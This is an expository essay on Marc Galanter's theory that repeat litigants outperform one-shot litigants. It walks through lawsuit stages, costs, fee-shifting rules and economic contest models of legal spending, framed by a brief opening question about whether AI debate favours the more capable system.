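# Repeat players, unequal resources and attrition in litigation, and what they suggest about AI debate

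## What does a lawsuit demand of the two sides?

In civil litigation, one party asks a court to order another to pay money, or to do or stop doing something, because of a legal wrong. The two parties have the same formal standing before the court, but they seldom have the same money, staff or experience. The American legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that, even where the rules are neutral and judges apply them impartially, parties who litigate often and have the means to plan for the long run tend to do better than parties who come to court once. Researchers have tested this claim for fifty years, largely by comparing how often different kinds of party win. A similar question arises in AI debate, a method of supervision in which two AI systems argue opposing answers before a weaker judge. The method depends on the system with the correct answer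 tending to win, and it is not obvious that this still happens when the other system is more capable or has more computing power.

Galanter's two types of party, repeat players and one-shotters, recur throughout the research. A repeat player, such as an insurance company or a prosecutor, litigates many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them, and can pursue long-run interests. A one-shotter rarely goes to court and has a claim too large or too small to manage routinely. Divorcing spouses are one-shotters, and so are people hurt in car crashes, whose claims may be large relative to everything else they own. A shopper who was sold less than she paid for has a claim that is too small, because enforcing it would cost more than she could recover. Galanter treated the types as the ends of a continuum, and frequent appearances in court do not by themselves make a party a full repeat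 player. A destitute alcoholic, for example, may face charges again and again without the resources to bargain or plan. The advantages Galanter attributed to repeat players range from writing the contract beforehand to choosing which cases to appeal.

### The adversarial premise

American and English courts leave most of the work of a case to the parties. Each side finds its own witnesses, hires its own experts and decides which arguments to make, and the judge or jury chooses between the two cases. Galanter called courts "passive", meaning that they act only when a party starts the process. The premise is that two opponents, each with a reason to look for weak points in the other's story, will between them bring out what the judge needs to know.

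That works only if both sides can investigate. American judges can appoint independent experts but rarely do, so if one side cannot afford an engineer, the court will usually hear only the other side's engineer. Often one side does not even have a lawyer. The National Center for State Courts (2015), a research body that serves the state courts, examined 925,344 civil cases that ended in ten urban counties in 2012–13 and found that at least one party had no lawyer in 76 percent of them. It called the idea that both sides are competently represented "an illusion". Most of those cases concerned debts and rent, however. Both sides had lawyers in 64 percent of tort cases, which are claims for injury and similar wrongs.

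### From complaint to appeal

Suppose a metal press closes on a factory worker's hand. In most of the United States she cannot sue her employer, because workers' compensation replaces such a claim, but she can sue the press's manufacturer, claiming that the safety guard was defective. She is a one-shotter. The manufacturer is a repeat player if it sells many presses and has faced such claims before. It probably has an insurer, which is an even clearer example of a repeat player.

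*Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (Hannaford-Agor and Waters, 2013) is the best available guide to what each stage of a lawsuit costs. It surveyed experienced American trial lawyers about how many hours a "typical" case takes at each stage, then multiplied the hours by the lawyers' billing rates. If a case goes through every stage, the median cost to each side ranges from about $43,000 for a car accident to $122,000 for professional malpractice. These figures are rough, because only 312 of some 6,500 lawyers answered in whole or part, and many found a typical case hard to imagine. The survey had no category for defective products, but a dispute over the design of a press depends on engineering evidence, so its cost is plausibly closer to that of a malpractice case than a car accident case.

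| Stage | Main work | Share of lawyer and paralegal hours, across six case types |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | Investigation, complaint, answer | 6–12% |
| Discovery | Documents, sworn testimony, experts | 19–25% |
| Settlement | Negotiation, mediation | 6–9% |
| Pretrial motions | Written and oral argument to the judge | 10–15% |
| Trial | Preparing and presenting witnesses | 34–46% |
| After trial | Further motions, any appeal | 7–9% |

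The worker spends first. Her lawyer interviews her, looks into the accident and drafts a complaint, the document that opens the case by setting out the harm, how the manufacturer caused it and what she wants the court to order. She also pays a filing fee, though the U.S. Courts guide *Civil Cases* explains that a federal court can waive it for someone who cannot afford it. Once she has served the complaint, the manufacturer must spend too. Federal rules generally give it 21 days to answer, and if it ignores the complaint, it risks a default judgment, which means losing without a contest.

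The manufacturer can also impose costs on her in return by filing a motion to dismiss, which her lawyer must answer. The motion may argue, for instance, that the law gives no remedy even if the facts she alleges are true. Since 2009 a plaintiff in federal court has also had to allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, which is harder when the best evidence is still in the other side's files. Lawyers seem to know that this requirement favours defendants. In the Federal Judicial Center's *FJC Civil Rules Survey, Preliminary Report to the Committee*, those who mainly represented defendants tended to favour raising pleading standards, while those who mainly represented plaintiffs tended to oppose it.

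The next stage is discovery, in which each side must give the other documents and testimony before trial. This is where each side has the most power to raise the other's costs. The worker's lawyer can write a page or two asking for every design drawing, test result and earlier complaint about the press. The manufacturer must then find the documents, pay lawyers to review them, and hand them over. The manufacturer can also question the worker, her doctors and her workmates under oath, in sessions called depositions, and her lawyer must prepare for and attend each one. If her lawyer's request for documents is broad, the manufacturer can respond with a mass of them that her lawyer has to read. Both sides will also want an engineer as an expert witness.

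Lawyers and researchers disagree about how heavy this burden is in practice. The National Center for State Courts reports frequent complaints that discovery costs more than the case is worth, and partly blames lawyers who bill by the hour. The practising lawyer J. Douglas Richards replies that such complaints lack evidence, and cites a 2009 Federal Judicial Center study in which the median cost of discovery was as low as 1.6 percent of the stakes. Both may be right, because a median doesn't show how much the most expensive cases cost, and a sum that is trivial in a large federal case can exceed the value of a small state one.

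Judges have some power to limit what each side demands. Since December 2015, the federal rule has allowed a party to demand only information that is relevant and "proportional to the needs of the case", according to the official note on the page for EDRM's *Rule 26*. A judge may also require a conference before anyone files a motion about discovery. Many judges find that this settles most such disputes with less delay, according to a note in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. But a judge has to learn of an excessive demand before limiting it, and somebody has to pay a lawyer to object.

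After discovery, either side can move for summary judgment. The judge then decides all or part of the case on paper if no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favours one side. This gives the manufacturer a chance to win before a jury sees the worker's hand. Even if the motion fails, the worker has had to assemble her evidence and argue from it in writing, probably with an expert's report, and she still has to pay for a trial.

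The two sides can settle at any point, even while a jury is deliberating. In a settlement the worker gives up her claim, normally in return for money, and the terms often stay secret. Judges encourage settlement because it saves money and time, and Galanter treated courts' lack of resources to give every case a full hearing as a basic feature of the system. Neither side can make the other settle, but either can refuse and so force both into the next stage. In the survey by Hannaford-Agor and Waters, a car-accident case that settled after discovery cost each side between $5,000 and $36,000 in lawyers' fees. One that went through trial cost each side between $18,000 and $109,000, including experts.

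Trial is the most expensive stage because witnesses, experts and lawyers must all prepare and then appear. The plaintiff presents her witnesses first. A federal civil jury has six to twelve members, and its verdict must be unanimous unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

The loser may then appeal, asking a higher court to correct errors. Appeal judges work from the written record and do not hear the witnesses again, so an appeal usually costs less than the trial did, but the winner must still pay lawyers to defend the judgment. If the worker won, she may also have to wait longer for her money. She will already have waited a long time. Tort cases in the National Center for State Courts' sample took 16 months on average, even though most of them never reached trial.

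### The burden of proof

After all this, the jury may still not know whether the guard was defective. The burden of proof then determines who loses. In a civil trial the plaintiff, here the worker, carries that burden. The Nebraska Supreme Court explains to prospective jurors that this means she has to persuade the judge or jury of her view. She must show by a "preponderance of the evidence" that her claim is more likely true than not, so she loses if the jurors find the two sides' accounts equally likely. This standard can be read as a probability above one half, which is far below the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires.

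She must also meet the standard on every essential element of her claim, including that the press was defective, that the defect caused her injury and that she suffered a loss. According to the guide to civil cases that U.S. Courts publishes for journalists, a defendant can ask for judgment as soon as the plaintiff's last witness has testified, on the ground that she has failed to prove one of these elements. The manufacturer therefore does not need its own theory of the accident. It has to prove only its own defences, such as that she sued too late. On every other issue, leaving the jurors in doubt helps it as much as disproving her case. Technical evidence that jurors cannot follow may leave them in doubt, though it can also confuse them in her favour.

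### Who pays the lawyers

Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Under the English rule, the loser also pays the winner's reasonable legal costs. Suppose each side spends $50,000 and the worker's claim is worth $80,000. If she wins, she keeps $30,000 under the American rule and close to $80,000 under the English rule. If she loses, she is down $50,000 under the American rule and up to $100,000 under the English rule.

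The English rule thus makes a small but strong claim worth bringing, but it also makes losing more expensive for the person least able to afford it. The American rule reduces that expense, but it lets a party run up its opponent's costs without ever having to repay them, even if it loses. Both rules have exceptions. Some American statutes let winning plaintiffs recover their fees, notably in civil rights cases, and since 2013 England has largely protected losing injury claimants from having to pay the defendant's costs.

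American injury victims seldom pay their lawyers by the hour. The lawyer usually works for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the client recovers and nothing if she loses. This shifts the risk from the client to the lawyer, who also gains much of the say over whether to sue. Hannaford-Agor and Waters observe that these lawyers weigh the likely fee against the time and money required when deciding whether to take a case. A worker with a good claim but a minor injury may therefore be unable to find a lawyer.

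### How cases end

Few cases reach trial. Federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and only 1,681 of them, or 0.4 percent, had reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. One category of personal-injury suit accounted for 162,125 of the closed cases, but without it the share is still only about 0.6 percent. In 1990, 4.3 percent of cases reached trial. The number of cases reaching trial also fell over that period, from 9,263 to 1,681, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*, so the growing caseload does not fully explain the lower share. Claims like the worker's also rarely go to trial in state courts. *How Low Can They Go?*, by the advocacy group Center for Justice & Democracy, collects state figures for 2024. In fifteen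 of the eighteen states that reported on product-liability cases, juries decided 2.3 percent of them or fewer.

Probably fewer than 5 percent of civil cases end with a trial verdict, and lawyers often wrongly infer that all the others settle, as Barkai and Kent (2014) point out in *Let's Stop Spreading Rumors About Settlement and Litigation*. Judges dismiss some cases and decide others on motions, and many defendants never respond. In the National Center for State Courts' sample, 46 percent of all cases ended in a judgment, most of them probably by default. Only 15 percent of tort cases ended in a judgment. Courts listed another 32 percent of tort cases as settled and 39 percent as dismissed, but an unknown share of those dismissals followed a settlement. The other dismissals include claims that plaintiffs withdrew or stopped pursuing, and the records do not show how many of those had merit.

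The sums at issue help to explain why so few people litigate to the end. In that sample, half of the tort judgments that awarded money were for $6,000 or less. Hannaford-Agor and Waters estimate that each side spends about seven times that amount to take an ordinary car-accident case through trial. The National Center for State Courts concluded that many people with good claims, and many with good defences, cannot afford to litigate them.

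## Why would parties who litigate often have an advantage?

Galanter argued that the same rules and costs affect parties differently, depending on how often they expect to be in court and how much they have at stake each time. Cost alone cannot explain why one kind of party would do better than another, because litigation is expensive for everyone. Unlike most legal scholars, who began with the rules and their effect on the parties, Galanter began with the parties and asked what each kind would sensibly do and how their choices would change the rules.

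Galanter worked out the core of the essay in 1970, when many American lawyers hoped that the courts would shift power towards the poor. He then knew India's legal system better than America's, as he recalled in *Farther Along* (1999). His research on India's law against untouchability had made him doubt such hopes, because grand reforms there had produced largely symbolic results. About a dozen law reviews rejected the essay, and he eventually published it in a journal he edited. By 1999 scholars had cited it more often than any other work in the social study of law, according to *From the Editor* (Silbey, 1999).

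### The assumptions

Galanter imagined a society much like the United States, in which parties with unequal wealth and power have opposing interests. He did not need to assume that judges were corrupt or prejudiced, because he thought some ordinary features of courts were enough:

- The rules and procedures are complex, so parties hire specialists when they can.
- Judges are passive, and treat the parties as equally able to bring cases and evidence.
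- The courts are overloaded, so they allow or encourage parties to settle.
- Judges partly make the law as they decide cases, so a decision today can change the results of later ones.

Galanter also distinguished the higher courts and other bodies that announce rules from the local courts, police and agencies that apply them. Many rules have little effect locally because officials there lack the money, skill or will to apply them. He called the extent to which a rule takes effect in practice its "penetration".

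### Preparation, expertise and relations with officials

Galanter listed nine advantages of repeat players, some of which arise before any dispute. A company that has faced lawsuits before knows what a judge will look for, so it can write the standard contract, demand a deposit and keep records to use as evidence. The manufacturer of the metal press can print a warning label, have each buyer sign for the safety manual and file its test results. The worker does nothing similar, because she has no reason to think she will ever sue.

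A repeat player can also fit its business to a rule that judges developed for another purpose. Galanter's example was the "holder in due course" doctrine, under which someone who bought a debt in good faith could collect it despite most arguments about the original sale. The doctrine existed to help commercial paper circulate, but sellers and lenders built consumer credit around it. A shop could sell a refrigerator on credit and sell the debt to a finance company, and the buyer then had to keep paying even if the refrigerator did not work.

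Experience also makes each case cheaper. A company that has defended fifty similar claims already knows the expert witnesses and has drafted most of its argument. An insurer can have experienced claims adjusters handle routine negotiations instead of lawyers. An injured person has no adjuster and must either pay a lawyer or handle the claim alone.

Repeat players also get to know the officials. Galanter quoted a 1969 study by Herbert Jacob of creditors who regularly sought garnishment, an order that takes a debt out of the debtor's wages. The court clerk scheduled cases so that one or two of these creditors appeared each day, which evened out his work and saved them from coming daily. He became more receptive to the creditor's account than the debtor's simply because he knew the creditor, though Jacob saw no other favouritism. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in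 the Supreme Court, had earned similar trust by bringing few appeals and preparing them well. When the justices or their clerks wanted the key issues of a complicated case quickly, they reportedly turned to the government's brief. Of the nine advantages, this one fits least well with the assumption that courts are impartial, although nobody in either example had to intend a favour.

### Reputation and the odds

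A repeat player bargains with its future opponents in mind. If an insurer refuses to pay more than a certain sum and then gives in, later claimants will demand more. The insurer therefore has a reason to stick to its limit, and the claimant knows this. A one-shotter has no reputation to protect, so her threat to go to trial is harder to believe.

*Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, 1999) quotes at length from a 1995 job discrimination case in which Judge Richard Posner cited Galanter on a closely related point. Posner wrote that the likely award to an hourly worker is seldom large enough to justify spending much on evidence. The employer has reason to spend heavily even on a small claim, because a tough defence deters other employees from suing. Posner was not confident that the employer had acted lawfully, but the worker lost because he had not presented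 enough evidence to get past the employer's motion, perhaps for lack of money. Posner still thought that the procedures protecting the employer were necessary to tell real cases of discrimination from spurious ones.

A repeat player can also spread its risk across many cases. Suppose the worker has an even chance of winning $80,000 at trial and otherwise gets nothing. Her claim is worth $40,000 on average, before legal costs, but she gets only one trial and may be unable to risk getting nothing, so she might accept $25,000. An insurer with 200 such claims will pay an average of about $40,000 on those that go to trial. It can offer everyone $25,000, go to trial against those who refuse, and save an average of about $15,000 on each person who accepts.

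The advantage varies with the size of the claim. Galanter cited studies of car accident claims that found insurers overpaid small claims and underpaid large ones. He suggested that insurers overpaid small claims because fighting them cost too much and their staff were under pressure to close files. People with large claims accepted too little because they could not bear the delay and the risk.

### Playing for rules

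The remaining advantages concern the law itself. A repeat player can lobby for rules that suit it, and its experience makes it more persuasive. It can also try to get such rules from judges. Galanter divided the outcome of a case into what the parties win or lose now and how the decision affects later cases. A one-shotter cares almost entirely about the immediate result. Two parents fighting over custody of their only child, for example, have little reason to care how the judgment will affect other parents. But a repeat player may accept a worse result today if the resulting rule will help it often enough.

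His main example came from a 1966 study by Stewart Macaulay of American car manufacturers and their dealers. A federal statute, which Macaulay called the Good Faith Act, let dealers sue manufacturers for acting in bad faith, for instance when cancelling a franchise. The manufacturers wanted judges to interpret the statute so that their field staff would know what they could safely do. Losing one case would do them little harm, but a dealer whose franchise was cancelled might lose his whole business.

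The manufacturers defended and appealed the cases in which the facts were bad for the dealer, and they could settle those in which the facts were good for him. The dealers generally accepted settlements because they wanted money more than a precedent. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 on lawyers in a case it could have settled for $10,000. This would be foolish if it faced only one case, but it could make sense if it faced many. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a favourable precedent would save the manufacturer $2,000 on each of 30 later claims, or $60,000 in all, and an unfavourable one would cost it the same amount. Ignoring any damages in the case itself, fighting would be worth the extra $30,000 if the manufacturer had more than a 75% chance of winning.

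| Manufacturer's chance of winning | Average gain from the precedent | Extra cost of fighting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $48,000 | $30,000 | Fight |
| 75% | $30,000 | $30,000 | Either |
| 60% | $12,000 | $30,000 | Settle |

With these figures, the manufacturer should settle even some cases it would probably win. The dealer would get none of the $60,000, because he doesn't expect to sue again. Other dealers might benefit a great deal if he won, but they aren't helping to pay his legal fees.

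The difference in experience added to the effect. A dealer's lawyer usually had no background in arguing under the statute, and if he worked for a share of the winnings, he could spend only limited time on the case. The manufacturers' lawyers improved the same basic brief from one case to the next, and could advise the company on what records to keep. Macaulay found that the resulting series of precedents favoured the manufacturers. This could have happened even if every judge decided correctly on the facts before him, because the judges seldom saw the cases in which the manufacturers had behaved worst.

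Some of Galanter's other evidence for selective litigation is weaker. He noted that the Solicitor General approved an appeal to the Supreme Court in only a tenth of the cases where the government could have appealed, while the government's opponents appealed in nearly half. The government won about 70 percent of the appeals it brought. But parties who appealed to the Supreme Court generally won about two-thirds of the time, so choosing its appeals carefully seems to have helped the government little. Its advantage over other parties was much larger when its opponents appealed. It won 56 percent of those cases in 1964–66, while an ordinary party would have won about a third.

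A favourable rule helps a party only if people apply it. Galanter thought that repeat players were better at judging which rules would take effect in practice, and better able to pay for the lawyers and monitoring needed to enforce them. They can accept losing on a rule that will have little practical effect. In Detroit's landlord and tenant court, for example, tenants gained new defences against eviction, such as the landlord's own breach of the lease. According to a 1973 study by Mosier and Soble, tenants raised the new defences in only 3 percent of cases, and landlords still got everything they asked for in 97 percent. Mosier and Soble believed that many more tenants had a valid defence.

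Rules can come to favour repeat players even if every rule starts out as a fair compromise. Ideas of fairness change, but legislators and judges have time to revise only some of the outdated rules, and they tend to choose the ones somebody presses them to change. Organised parties are better at pressing, so they benefit from new ideas of fairness sooner, while outdated rules that hurt one-shotters stay in force longer.

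Galanter did not think this strategy was the main influence on the law. Legal tradition, ideas from outside the law and the preferences of judges all matter, and he observed that only a small fraction of litigation involves a dispute about what the rule is. Settling is also a less useful way to avoid a precedent when the other side's lawyers share information. Galanter had heard that lawyers in car accident cases treated past settlements almost as precedents. Even the dealers gained something from the Good Faith Act, because Macaulay found that its most important effect was to strengthen their position in informal negotiations with the manufacturers.

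### Who sues whom

The advantage should appear only when a repeat player faces a one-shotter. Galanter therefore sorted litigation into four pairings, by which kind of party sues and which kind defends.

| Who sues whom | Examples | What Galanter expected |
|---|---|---|
| One-shotter sues one-shotter | Divorce, custody, inheritance | Mostly private settlements that a judge approves; few appeals |
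| Repeat player sues one-shotter | Prosecutor and accused, lender and debtor, landlord and tenant | The great bulk of litigation; routine mass processing |
| One-shotter sues repeat player | Injury victim and insurer, dealer and manufacturer | Few cases, apart from injury claims |
| Repeat player sues repeat player | Union and company, regulator and firm | Few cases, but many appeals and detailed law |

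He thought most litigation consisted of repeat players suing one-shotters as a regular part of their business. He cited Craig Wanner's study of 7,900 civil cases in three cities, in which businesses and governments brought almost six cases in ten and individuals were the defendants in two-thirds. In a survey of small claims courts in four small Californian towns, individuals made up 16 percent of the plaintiffs but over 93 percent of the defendants. This part of his account has held up well, since debts and rent still made up much of the caseload in the National Center for State Courts' sample from 2012–13.

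People with injury claims, like the injured worker, are the only large group of one-shotters who sue repeat players. Their claims are common because of the contingency fee. In other suits by one-shotters against repeat players, the plaintiff is usually someone who has permanently broken with an organisation, such as a dismissed employee, and wants outside help against it.

Repeat players who expect to keep doing business with each other seldom sue, because each can punish the other by taking its business elsewhere. Galanter expected exceptions where this threat is weak. For example, a company cannot stop dealing with its government, two insurers may have no continuing relationship to protect, and a group that litigates about religion in schools may care more about the principle than about any bargain. When two repeat players do litigate, both can pay for appeals and both care about the resulting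 rule, so neither has the advantage that the car manufacturers had over their dealers.

### Lawyers and overloaded courts

Galanter thought a one-shotter could gain only some of a repeat player's advantages by hiring a lawyer who handles many injury claims. Such a lawyer is a repeat player herself, and she brings expertise, lower costs per case, familiarity with the court and a more believable threat to go to trial. But she is hired after the accident, when it is too late to change the contract or the records.

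An injured worker's lawyer cannot treat her clients as a single series of cases. An insurer's lawyer can advise it to drop one case to avoid a precedent that would hurt it in others, but professional ethics forbid the worker's lawyer to talk a client into dropping a claim for the sake of other injured workers. The lawyer's own interests may also differ from the client's. Galanter cited Douglas Rosenthal's finding that, for all but the largest injury claims, a lawyer lost money by preparing thoroughly instead of settling early. The lawyer will also negotiate with the same insurers again, but probably won't represent the same client again.

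Repeat players could buy legal services steadily and in bulk, and have lawyers plan ahead to prevent disputes. The specialists who served one-shotters tended to have less prestige and to work alone. They also had trouble finding clients, partly because the profession's rules restricted advertising. That obstacle has shrunk since the Supreme Court struck down blanket bans on lawyers' advertising in 1977. In *A Classic at 25*, Lempert (1999) argues that Galanter did not adequately recognise how much a one-shotter can gain from an experienced lawyer, and calls this "a major omission". That seems too harsh, because Galanter gave lawyers a section of the essay, but he may well have underestimated how much they could reduce repeat players' advantage.

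Differences between the parties matter more when courts are overloaded. Delay reduces the value of an award, and keeping a case going costs money. Officials who need to reduce their caseloads prefer quick bargains to full hearings. All this helps the party that already has the money or property, usually the repeat player, because it arranged the transaction that way. Lawyers had long understood this. Galanter quotes a speech in which William Howard Taft, a former president, described delay as a great advantage to the litigant with "the longer purse".

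Overload also forces officials to choose who waits. One court that Galanter mentioned kept its commercial cases up to date and delayed only injury claims awaiting a jury. In the Detroit court, judges went through the whole day's list, which took about 45 minutes, before dismissing an absent landlord's case, but they gave late tenants no such allowance. The court changed the practice once the researchers asked about it, which suggests that nobody had thought much about whom it helped. Delay occasionally helps the one-shotter instead. For example, a defendant free on bail may gain if the prosecution's case weakens with time.

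### What Galanter did not claim

Galanter warned at the start of his essay that its assertions were "speculative and tentative". He drew on other people's studies, some of them small and local, and offered his account of the four pairings as conjecture. Silbey describes the essay as an attempt to provoke discussion as much as to reach definite conclusions.

He also distinguished repeat players from the rich. Most American repeat players are larger and richer than most one-shotters, but a wealthy person on trial for a crime may be a one-shotter, and a government agency sometimes litigates on behalf of the poor. He claimed that repeat players' position in litigation gives them an advantage, which adds to the other advantages they tend to have already. Grossman and colleagues point out that readers often wrongly attribute to him a theory of class power, in which rich organisations always win.

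One-shotters also have an advantage, because they can be reckless. Someone who will never deal with the manufacturer again doesn't need to fear retaliation. She may even gain from seeming irrational, because an opponent who believes she will fight no matter what has more reason to settle. A repeat player would find it harder to keep up that image. But a one-shotter's threat works only if she can do real damage and convince the other side that she will, and many one-shotters lack both the money and the nerve.

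Repeat players also make mistakes. Most are organisations, which act through employees with interests of their own. Galanter noted that insurers took some large claims to trial when settling would have been better for the company, because approving a big payment could damage an employee's career. In 1999 he wrote that he still expected companies to be more capable litigants on the whole, despite such blunders. He added that he would say more about how the parties are organised if he were writing the essay again.

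### Resources and repeat play

*The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* (Epp, 1999) distinguishes two related claims in Galanter's essay. The first is that parties with more resources generally do better because they are more likely to be repeat players who can plan for the long term. If so, organisations should usually beat individuals. The second is that weaker parties can improve their position by organising themselves as repeat players and getting better legal help. If so, a tenants' union should do better than the same tenants would separately, even if the law stays the same. Galanter thought that organising weaker parties was the most promising kind of reform.

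Epp regards this as a tension that helps explain the essay's influence, not as a mistake. The two claims are compatible. If repeat play gives rich parties their advantage, poorer parties should gain by becoming repeat players. But they gain much less if the advantage comes mainly from money, because a tenants' union may still have far less money than the landlord.

Lempert objects that repeat players also tend to be wealthy and powerful, so their success does not show that repeat play caused it. He notes that repeat criminal defendants do worse than first-time defendants, partly because of their records. He suspects that repeat play usually helps only when combined with wealth and power, and that it matters less than they do.

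Galanter's definition of a repeat player partly answers this counterexample, because it excludes people who lack the resources to plan for the long run. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because it combines experience with resources. To separate them, researchers would have to compare parties who are equally rich but differ in how often they litigate. The more experienced parties should do better if repeat play matters in itself, but not if only money matters.

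Some of the nine advantages depend more on money and others more on repetition. Lobbying and enforcing a favourable rule mainly take money. A clerk's trust comes mostly from repeated contact. Playing for rules requires both, because a party needs enough money to fight the first case and later cases in which to use the precedent. A rich company facing its first lawsuit would have no such series of cases, but it could hire lawyers who had argued the same point many times.

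## How much can spending outweigh the merits?

Better lawyers help a rich party only to the extent that their work sways judges and juries. Economists have tried to work out how large this effect is by modeling a lawsuit as a contest in which each side's chance of winning depends on the merits and on both sides' effort. The idea comes from research on rent-seeking, or spending resources to capture existing wealth, as when companies lobby for a monopoly. In *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game*, Farmer and Pecorino (1999) note that civil trials are unusual among such contests because the merits influence who wins, and because rules such as making the loser pay the winner's legal costs rarely exist elsewhere.

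### The contest model

Suppose the injured worker's lawyers make an effort x and the manufacturer's make an effort y. Effort here means work of a given quality, not money. The merits of her case are θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1, and her chance of winning is p:

p = θxᵐ / (θxᵐ + (1 − θ)yᵐ)

Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, used a formula of this kind. It is easier to read as odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

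p / (1 − p) = [θ / (1 − θ)] × (x / y)ᵐ

If both sides make the same effort, p equals θ, so at θ = 0.8 she would win 80% of the time. The exponent m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly the outcome responds to relative effort. At m = 0, effort makes no difference. At m = 1, doubling her effort relative to the manufacturer's doubles her odds, and at m = 0.5 it multiplies them by about 1.4.

In *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, Katz shows how a court could come to behave like this. He imagines a judge who takes the number of arguments the plaintiff makes, subtracts the number the defendant makes, adjusts the total for the merits, and finds for the plaintiff if the result exceeds a random number. The random number represents everything the parties cannot predict, such as the judge's background. The formula above follows if each doubling of effort produces the same number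 of extra arguments and the random number has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped.

### How much each side spends

Each side chooses its effort by comparing what more work would gain with what it would cost. Let V₁ be the difference in dollars between winning and losing for the worker, and V₂ the same difference for the manufacturer. A unit of effort costs the worker c₁ and the manufacturer c₂. The worker chooses her effort x to maximize V₁p − c₁x.

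If she raises her effort by 1%, her odds rise by about m%, and her chance of winning rises by about m × p(1 − p) percentage points. She should keep going until that gain is worth no more than the extra 1% on her bill. The manufacturer reasons in the same way, so when neither side can do better by changing its effort, which economists call a Nash equilibrium, they spend:

c₁x = m × p(1 − p) × V₁

c₂y = m × p(1 − p) × V₂

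Dividing the first line by the second gives x / y = (V₁c₂) / (V₂c₁). Putting this into the formula for the odds gives the result, which holds for m up to 1:

p / (1 − p) = [θ / (1 − θ)] × [(V₁c₂) / (V₂c₁)]ᵐ

Suppose that θ is 0.8 and the claim is worth $80,000 to both sides. The manufacturer has fought similar claims before and has engineers on its staff, so the worker may have to pay more for equally good work. The table compares equal costs with costs that are four times as high for the worker.

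| Decisiveness | Her cost per unit of effort | Her chance of winning | Each side spends | Value of the claim to her, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | Same as the manufacturer's | 80% | $12,800 | $51,200 |
| m = 1 | Four times as high | 50% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| m = 0.5 | Same as the manufacturer's | 80% | $6,400 | $57,600 |
| m = 0.5 | Four times as high | 67% | $8,900 | $44,400 |

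The two sides spend equal amounts of money in every row because they have the same amount at stake. But with a fourfold disadvantage, the worker's money buys only a quarter as much effort. A researcher comparing the two sides' legal bills would therefore see no inequality, even at m = 1, where the disadvantage turns a strong case into an even one.

The disadvantage also makes both sides spend more, because her higher costs have turned a fairly clear case into a close one, and extra effort is worth most when the result is in doubt. Katz also finds that close cases lead to more spending in his more general model. He admits this would be hard to test, because researchers cannot observe how close a case is, and the cases that reach trial differ from those that settle.

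Hirshleifer and Osborne judge the outcome of a contest by its total cost and by its justice, which they define as how closely the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's true fault. By that definition, the outcomes in the rows with equal costs are just at either value of m, but litigation costs twice as much at m = 1. When costs are unequal, a higher m makes the result both more expensive and less just. This definition suits an accident for which both sides share the blame better than it suits this one. If the guard really was defective, a court that finds for the worker 80% of the time is still wrong in one case out of five.

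### Larger stakes

A party that plays for rules has more at stake than the sum its opponent is claiming, which the model represents as a larger V₂. For the car manufacturer, a favourable precedent was worth $60,000 and an unfavourable one cost the same amount, so the precedent alone makes a difference of $120,000. If the dealer is claiming $40,000, the manufacturer has $160,000 at stake, four times as much as the dealer. With equal costs and m = 1, a dealer with a θ of 0.8 again has only a 50% chance of winning.

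| Merits of the dealer's case | His chance of winning | He spends | Manufacturer spends | Value of the claim to him, after costs | Manufacturer's average result if it fights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.8 | 50% | $10,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | Loses $60,000 |
| θ = 0.5 | 20% | $6,400 | $25,600 | $1,600 | Gains $2,400 |

The dealer with the strong case should accept any settlement above $10,000, and the manufacturer should readily pay that much. The manufacturer should fight the dealer whose case is even, although that dealer would settle for less than $2,000. Macaulay found this pattern in the dealers' lawsuits. Larger stakes, unlike a cost advantage, show up in the legal bills, since the manufacturer in this example spends four times as much as the dealer.

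Some evidence supports this part of the model. *Estimating the Costs and Benefits of the Judiciary* (De Mot, Fabbri and Rickman, 2018), a review for the Dutch judiciary's council, reports that empirical studies find higher spending when the stakes are higher.

Katz proved that, in his model, a party with lower costs or higher stakes is more likely to win, but he didn't show that repeat players have these advantages. His claim that the results "formally confirm" Galanter's argument is therefore too strong. His proof also leaves out the advantages that repeat players gain before a dispute starts, which change θ. If warning labels and signed forms reduced the worker's θ from 0.8 to 0.6, a fourfold cost disadvantage at m = 1 would leave her with a 27% chance of winning instead of 50%.

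One part of Galanter's definition seems to favor the one-shotter, who is often the party with more at stake relative to its means. If the claim mattered four times as much to her as to the manufacturer, and their costs were equal, the formula would give her a 94% chance of winning at m = 1. But that chance depends on her spending four times as much as the manufacturer, which she probably can't afford.

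Under the formula, each side can spend as much as is worth spending, so the formula understates the importance of wealth. The worker with the fourfold cost disadvantage, for example, would like to spend $20,000. If she can raise only $5,000, the manufacturer's best response is to spend $15,000, and her chance of winning falls from 50% to 25%, unless a lawyer working for a contingency fee supplies the rest of the money.

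### What determines decisiveness?

The answer depends heavily on m, whose value in these examples is an assumption. In Katz's model, a more erratic judge responds less to the merits as well as to effort. If the random element doubled, the worker's chance of winning would fall from 80% to 67% with equal costs and stay at 50% with a fourfold disadvantage. A lower m helps her only if the court responds less to effort but just as much to the merits.

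A change in procedure might achieve that. Parisi's *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* compares adversarial courts with the inquisitorial courts common in continental Europe, where the judge does more of the investigating. It models the choice between them as a continuous scale. Moving towards the inquisitorial end would plausibly lower m, because the judge would find some of what the parties now have to find themselves.

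Farmer and Pecorino found that the case for making the loser pay both sides' lawyers is also very sensitive to m. Suppose both sides have equal costs and equally good cases, m is 0.5 and the claim is worth $80,000. Under the American rule, each side would spend $10,000. Under the English rule, each would spend $40,000, because the winner also escapes both sides' legal bills. The claim would then be worth nothing to the worker on average. As m approached 1, spending under the English rule would rise without limit.

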